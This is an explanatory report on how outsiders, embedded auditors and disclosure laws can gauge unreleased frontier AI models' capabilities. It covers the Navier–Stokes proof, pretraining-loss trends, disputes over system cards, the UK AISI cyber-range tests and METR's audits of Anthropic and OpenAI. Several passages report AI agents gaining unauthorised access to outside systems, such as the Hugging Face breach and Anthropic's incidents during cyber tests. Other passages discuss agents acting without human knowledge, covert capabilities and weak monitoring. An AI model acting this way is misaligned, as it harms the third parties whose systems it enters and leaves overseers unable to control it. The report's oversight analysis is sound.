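If an unreleased model has solved a problem, its developer has a model that can solve problems of that difficulty, at least under the same conditions. The result is therefore a lower bound on the developer's best capability.

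On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem. The proof shows that, under the equations for fluid flow, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* confirms that the public had no access to the model.

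OpenAI had been training this model since 28 August, the day it restarted a large training run after its summer pause, so that run may well have produced the model. It began using the model on 1 September, the day it rated Astra Critical. It released Astra on 3 September, while already using this much stronger model, and told the public about the stronger model on 8 September.

The bound applies to the whole system that produced the proof. About 10,000 agents working at once took 88 hours, which is 880,000 hours of work if all of them ran throughout, or about a century for a single agent. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI's researchers also steered the work by moving agents from other problems to this one and passing useful ideas between groups. A single copy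 of the model might achieve far less. However, the scale of the effort doesn't explain everything, because nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations in around 50 hours, with less than 1% of the effort.

Anyone can check the proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step, but that check can't confirm which model wrote it. OpenAI's announcement didn't report how Astra would have done with 10,000 agents and the same guidance. The evidence that the internal model is stronger than Astra therefore comes mainly from OpenAI's statement rather than the proof.

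A dispute over credit also complicates the inference slightly. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had been working on closely related problems. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models. If the model had learned a key idea from that data, the proof would be weaker evidence of what it can do alone. OpenAI also says that the proofs differ significantly.

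Anthropic published a comparable result on 2 December 2026, a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) that an internal model found the argument. Claude is the name of the whole model family, so the signature doesn't identify the model. An internal model isn't necessarily stronger than Mythos 5.2, so the result alone doesn't show how far Anthropic's best model is ahead of its public ones.

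Neither proof shows that a model has reached a cyber or biological threshold. A computer can check a mathematical agent's reasoning at once, but someone making a pathogen needs laboratory skills and has to wait for experiments. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists three skills that every past incident of severe harm required: finding advanced exploits, automating a whole attack, and operating consistently enough to expand the damage or avoid discovery. One success by thousands of agents is almost no evidence that a model can operate consistently.

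Agents that can cooperate for days on a proof may also be able to cooperate on an attack, as about 700 OpenAI agents did at Hugging Face. That is a good reason to test the model for hacking ability. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned monitoring and isolation but gave no rating for the model under the Preparedness Framework.

A lack of published results is much weaker evidence. OpenAI tried its model on all the open Millennium problems and moved agents away from the others once Navier–Stokes looked promising. It announced no other Millennium solution in September, but that does not show that the model couldn't find one.

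### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token of a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

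On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use the measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts them into the probability a model typically gave the correct token, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens, as is usual.

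| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. It plots each loss against the model's release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The chart also shows an internal OpenAI model, which METR left out of the fit.

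A company would need about five months to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the faster rate, compared with 2.7 years at the earlier rate.

The factor of seven depends on how METR fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times. Release dates can also mislead, because a company may finish pretraining a model long before releasing it. If OpenAI began releasing models sooner after pretraining, progress would look faster than it was.

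*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions two further problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The set of test code is also small. The researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but doubtful.

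Even if the break is real, the new rate may not last. LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. The break roughly coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman described in similar terms. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for omitting it.

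If the model with a loss of 0.76 was the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, as gw thinks likely, OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 in the three and a half years after GPT-4's release, or about 0.043 a year. That is roughly twice the earlier rate in METR's fit, rather than seven times that rate.

According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. So gw's explanation, that OpenAI was catching up, is probably partly right, but the apparent acceleration at Anthropic suggests that this wasn't the only cause.

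The loss record also confirms a gap between public and internal models. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, the company's strongest public model, so OpenAI had made progress in pretraining that its customers couldn't use.

### Why loss does not reveal a capability level

No framework sets a threshold at a particular loss. Setting one would require knowing which abilities appear at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted this for OpenAI's chart.

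Loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were roughly the same. GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among models with public weights, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). It is uncertain whether this also applies to closed models. If it does, a company whose loss stopped improving could still make its models more capable at about half the previous rate.

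The opposite error is also possible, because loss can improve quickly without an equally clear jump in test results. Techkoll reports that two capability indexes, one from METR and one from Epoch AI, show no break in early 2026. In an informal note, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. These differences could raise test scores without much change in loss, or hold scores back while loss improves.

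Pachocki wants companies to adopt limits on loss and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. In Anthropic's response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica explains two of Anthropic's worries: companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on loss would be easier to apply than a phrase like "many hardened real-world systems", but it would govern only part of what makes a model dangerous.

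Outsiders can draw similar inferences from other company figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity at Anthropic. Even if he is right, doubled productivity does not necessarily produce the doubled pace of progress that Anthropic's threshold requires.

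### Checking a system card against a framework

Outsiders can compare documents to see whether a developer has kept a promise. They find the version of the framework that was in force, identify what it requires at a given level, and check the model's system card for both the level and the required safeguards. If the card doesn't mention a required safeguard, that is a reason to ask questions but not proof of a breach, since the company may have safeguards it didn't describe.

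The clearest example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the warning score on all three cyber tests.

The Midas Project compared this rating with the Preparedness Framework's rule on misalignment safeguards for models rated High for cyber capability in large-scale internal use. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place before deployment. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that such a failure could be illegal as well as embarrassing, because a California law in force since January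 requires major developers to follow their own frameworks.

OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI reads the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models with High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It also admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

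Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also said OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, less advanced model had already led public tests of independent work.

The critics have the better argument about the text, since the framework's list of required safeguards does not mention autonomy. OpenAI also applied two standards of evidence to the same model. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy it relied on the model not having demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the cautious standard it used for cyber to autonomy as well, it would have needed to rule out long-range autonomy, which would have been difficult without a definitive test.

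OpenAI narrowed the factual dispute considerably by defending the lack of the extra safeguards as permissible instead of pointing to safeguards the critics had missed. If OpenAI's reading is right, the framework has a coverage gap for models with High cyber capability but without long-range autonomy. If the critics are right, the framework covered GPT-5.3-Codex and OpenAI failed to follow it. Neither conclusion would show that the model was dangerous, because compliance with a framework doesn't determine whether a model is harmful.

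Nolan reported no official finding either way in February. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The same system card also shows that models with different ratings can have nearly equal scores. OpenAI rated the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its operations were not consistent enough. OpenAI measured consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance. If this test decided the rating, OpenAI applied different safeguards to two nearly equal models, and a cautious reader should treat the older one as possibly High too.

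### Testing models after release

Anyone can test a public model, but usually with its safeguards on, so refusals can lower its scores. Evaluators with inside access may be able to have the safeguards removed.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports that, on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, GPT-5.2-Thinking refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 30% of questions, compared with 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. This made GPT-5.2-Thinking seem less knowledgeable. When deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts refusals and deliberately limited answers as successes.

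Suppose a model refuses 30% of questions and answers 80% of the rest correctly. A tester who counts refusals as failures will report 56%, while OpenAI's method, which counts them as successes, gives 86%. The model's real ability probably lies between the two, a range wide enough to contain many possible thresholds.

Safeguards can have an even larger effect on cyber tests. Under the ordinary settings, Astra completed very few of the exploit requests that it mostly completed for vetted defenders. A member of the public who tested it on launch day could therefore have badly underestimated what a criminal would gain by getting around the restrictions.

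A model's first scores also become outdated as people build better tools around it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives some indication of how much the test setting matters. Epoch found that progress had sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on its other measures, but not on an index based on WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on these restricted conditions. Someone who relied on WeirdML alone would have missed the improvement in models that could use tools.

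Public scores can also overstate capability. METR's *Notes* describes a study of code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. The changes passed the automatic checks, but the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them. METR adds that further prompting or human feedback might have produced better work, so the study does not show the best the agents could do.

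Repeated tests with different tools are therefore more useful than a single score at launch, but they don't directly measure the capabilities of unreleased models. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models to assess how quickly AI was becoming useful for AI research, so their evidence comes from weaker models than those companies may already be using for that work.

### What developers choose to publish

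Developers chose to release all of this evidence. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, saying it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. It did not have to name the kind of model that produced the proof, or to publish its losses, which Pachocki says gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Anthropic released its own loss curve twelve days later, after Mowshowitz and others called on companies to follow OpenAI's example.

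OpenAI also chose the test data, which come from its private code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Nobody can tell from the two charts which company is ahead, because Anthropic's curve uses different data. Companies keep similar control over some outside assessments. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up research at the company, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

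Published achievements are also likely to come from the least dangerous fields. A company gains prestige from a proof and can safely publish it in full. If an unreleased model designed a new pathogen or found a way into a power grid, the company would have good reasons to keep the details secret, and outsiders would have no comparable result from which to infer the danger.

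## What can auditors with inside access establish?

Companies choose which results to announce and how much of the evidence to show. Auditors with inside access can check some of what was left out, but only as far as the company allows. Some get to test a single model, while others work from the company's office.

### Degrees of access

| Access | What an auditor gains | Gaps it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
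| The public model | Tests with the safeguards on | A measurement gap, if the model can do something its developer had ruled out |
| The model without its safeguards | Scores that refusals do not lower | Measurement gaps that refusals would hide, and level gaps in abilities nobody had noticed |
| An internal model and its written reasoning | Tests of a model the public cannot try, and possible signs that it recognises a test or is holding back | The same two gaps, before release |
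| Company records | The developer's own results, estimates and logs of how staff use its models | Disclosure gaps and coverage gaps |
| Staff on site | Interviews, internal tools and the chance to ask for records the company did not think to offer | All four, within the agreed scope |

An auditor may have one kind of access without the others. METR staff who studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in late 2026 saw a lot of internal data, but they could not freely use the company's unreleased models.

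Testing a model without seeing the developer's records may not show the limits of its capabilities. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR could not set an upper bound on its capabilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic before saying so with more confidence.

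### The UK tests of Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's two Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off. It used Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier practice networks, it had no deliberately planted weak route for models to find.

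The models started with a connection to the network but no login details for its main systems. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI told them to take administrative control of the research systems and gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
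| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve runs put a lower bound of about 78% on the model's success rate, at 95% confidence. At any lower rate, twelve straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time (0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78). But every run attacked the same network, so the bound doesn't apply to other networks.

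AISI published a long list of caveats about the test. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. These conditions made the test easier than AISI intended, or than attacking a well-run company would be.

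The network may have been harder to attack in some respects, because it had no real users to make mistakes and none of the neglected old systems that attackers often exploit. AISI adds that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

The lack of defenders seems to be the most important caveat. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 52% on tests of evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it had improved at finding and exploiting flaws. A security team might therefore have caught GPT-6 Astra in a network that the model could break into when nobody was watching.

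AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. The results are mainly evidence about the threshold's second condition, which concerns devising new strategies for attacking hardened targets from only a high-level goal. The models were given only a high-level goal, and the network had no planted attack route. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. The results are weaker evidence about the first condition, because a single network can't show that a model finds unknown flaws in many critical systems.

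GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, failed the test, so the test separated a High model from two Critical ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives no results for other companies' models, though AISI expects to test some. A result for Anthropic's best model would be especially useful because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so outsiders have no rating to check.

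AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the launch, and published its results on 1 December, about two weeks after it. OpenAI had already rated the model Critical, so the delay did not leave the public with a lower rating than the evidence supported. If AISI had disagreed with OpenAI, customers would have been using the model for about two weeks before the public learned of the disagreement.

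### Four companies at once

METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by examining the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to the models and their unedited written reasoning, along with non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

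METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report.

METR assessed whole companies, whether or not they planned a launch. This helps with coverage gaps, because the review can include a model that staff use every day even if the developer never intends to sell it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives another reason to assess the whole company. Tests of a model alone leave out how secure the company's systems are, which partly determines how much harm the model could do there.

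METR assessed capability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to mimic sunlight. The most capable models completed almost all of its software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

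METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but could not have kept them going against a determined effort to stop them.

The exercise probably gave METR information that the public did not yet have. In March, the month of the leak, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's public report does not identify Mythos Preview as one of the models studied. An auditor can therefore know that a developer has not disclosed something and still be unable to tell the public.

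METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended. If the best models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would have grown by about 50% in that time. METR expected its conclusion to become outdated quickly.

METR openly described the weaknesses of the arrangement. Any company could have left without public notice before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. METR also accepted some redactions without mentioning them in the report, because it did not consider them highly relevant to its conclusions. It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected such decisions.

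### Checking Anthropic's Risk Reports

Reviewers can also start from a company's own argument, as METR (2026) did with Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

METR agreed with the conclusion but not with Anthropic's argument for it. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key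 field.

In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In that report, Anthropic made eight claims to support its case on misaligned models. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Another was that its safeguards would probably stop catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it knew about.

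The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the evidence far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

If safety depends mainly on what a model can't do, it may not last beyond the next model. It also depends heavily on the model's measured capability being close to its actual capability. Anthropic listed the possibility that its models had stronger covert capabilities than it believed.

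METR read an internal version of the report containing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They concern safeguards rather than capability, so this isn't strictly a disclosure gap, but the effect is similar because a reader of the public report would have trusted the monitoring more than the full evidence justified.

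The reviewers worked only from the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments.

### A disclosure gap in the same report

METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research, and this time it did find a gap in what was disclosed about capability. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version that METR read was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

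METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, and it matters mainly because Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling in the pace of AI progress. This close to the threshold, readers need to know how uncertain the company is about whether it has crossed it, and Anthropic gave that information only in the private version.

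METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR still found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic's policy calls for a published outside review of its Risk Reports once a model reaches the automated research threshold. To its credit, Anthropic has been inviting reviews without waiting for that. But the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold, so whether a review is required depends on a judgement that the reviewer may want to dispute.

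### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's review came out of a longer exercise in which the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

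METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Possible reasons are that the index understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models and that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

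The figure of 1.9 includes every cause of faster progress, not only AI. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, though it was very unsure. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

AI's estimated speedup depends on whether progress is compared with the past rate or with the rate expected without AI. Progress ran at 1.9 times the past rate. If AI caused 80% of the 0.9 increase, it added about 0.72, and progress without AI would have run at about 1.18 times the past rate. Progress was therefore only roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI (1.9 ÷ 1.18). Both figures are below 2, but the uncertainty in each is large enough to include it.

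Few outsiders can check METR's reasoning because of Anthropic's heavy redactions. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since a full account of how a company sped up its research could help its rivals do the same. The same concern is likely to make evidence of a dangerous speed-up among the hardest for an auditor to publish. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from it.

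Anthropic redacted a great deal in the longer exercise, although it could remove only non-public information. It had broader rights over the October review of the section on misalignment but cut nothing. An auditor with deeper access learns more, including more that the company will want to remove, so the wording of a redaction clause is a poor guide to how much the public will see.

### Assessors who stay

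Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun giving auditors longer-term access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use Anthropic's internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

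Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to give evaluators inside access. Under his plan, evaluators embedded in the company would check whether it follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. If the plan is carried out, they could examine research models that the frameworks barely mention, including prototypes like the one involved in the Hugging Face breach.

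OpenAI announced its own scheme a month after Anthropic, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

OpenAI's arrangement gives more organisations deep access, which should make it less likely that one team's blind spots decide the outcome, while Anthropic's gives one team a broader view. A fixed scope is easier to staff, but an assessor who has agreed to study only a model's reasoning may never learn that another team is running a stronger model. OpenAI's right to request a delay could also make a warning less useful if the company used it just before a launch, though a short delay is reasonable when an assessor has found a flaw that the company still needs to fix.

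Giving auditors access to records can also help by making the company search them again. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious. It might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to prepare the files for METR.

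### How strong a check is this?

Gyges (2026), probably the harshest critic of these arrangements, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

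Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is too generous. A bank supervisor has legal powers, while METR can't demand a document or stop a launch. Unless a law requires the audit, the company can also decide not to renew it.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. It takes no payment for its assessments, although it accepts free access to models. In 2026 it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, criticised it again in October, and in November disputed Anthropic's description of its position near a threshold. A captured auditor would probably not have done this. But METR agreed in all three reviews that the risk was low, so nobody yet knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

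A company could leave METR's spring pilot silently, but because Anthropic's current arrangement with METR is public, people would notice and ask why if Anthropic ended METR's access. That gives METR some leverage, though much less than a regulator has.

Redaction is harder to address. METR can reveal that Anthropic has removed something and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it, so readers know when evidence is missing, but they still have to take the conclusion on trust. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A test that a second auditor could repeat inside the same company would make a conclusion more credible without giving confidential details to competitors.

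The short study periods are a weakness, but probably a temporary one. A developer could in principle have delayed a risky use of a model until METR's one-month pilot ended, which would be much harder if auditors had continuing access. There would still be a delay between finding a problem and publishing it, and that delay matters more as models improve faster.

The shortage of auditors may last longer. METR is on both companies' lists, and some of the people who led its work on the four companies also investigated the Hugging Face breach. Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. People who can test a frontier model well are rare, and the companies being audited want to hire them too.

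Each new auditor is also another possible source of leaks. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but an organisation that holds secrets from several AI developers is an obvious target. A company can reasonably cite security as a reason to limit what auditors take away, but this is a better argument for having them work on its equipment than for keeping them out.

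## What must developers disclose by law, and would it reveal a gap?

Outsiders mostly learn about unreleased models when a company agrees to tell them or makes a mistake. Since 2025, the European Union and three American states have made some disclosure compulsory. But much of the information these laws require about unreleased models goes only to officials.

### The four regimes

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). Most of its duties and all of its fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

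New York and Illinois copied these definitions in the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), respectively. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's governor approved the first version of the RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law.

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly those whose abilities match those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Companies can comply in other ways, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance.

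| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Internal use | Regular summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same | Within the Code, but the Act may exempt it |
| Public documents | Framework; a report on each newly deployed model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
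| For officials only | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and Model Reports; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | No audit | No audit | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, or reasons for going without |
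| Whistleblowers | Protection for safety staff; anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the act | As in California, plus protection for any employee who reports a violation | EU whistleblower directive |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws require public reports only when a company deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use. A model that only employees use is not deployed, and neither is one that outsiders receive mainly to help develop or evaluate it. Companies can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

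Illinois doesn't require companies to have a framework until 2028, but the duty to publish a report on each new model has no such delay. That report must summarise risk assessments made under the framework, so it is unclear what a company without one must publish in 2027.

All three states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This is the state rule that deals most directly with a disclosure gap. Suppose the company that built Heron leaves its first result of three successes in forty online after a retest produced thirty. The company reported that result honestly at the time, and the laws don't specify whether leaving an outdated statement up counts as making it again. A company that publishes nothing about a model has made no statement for the rule to apply to.

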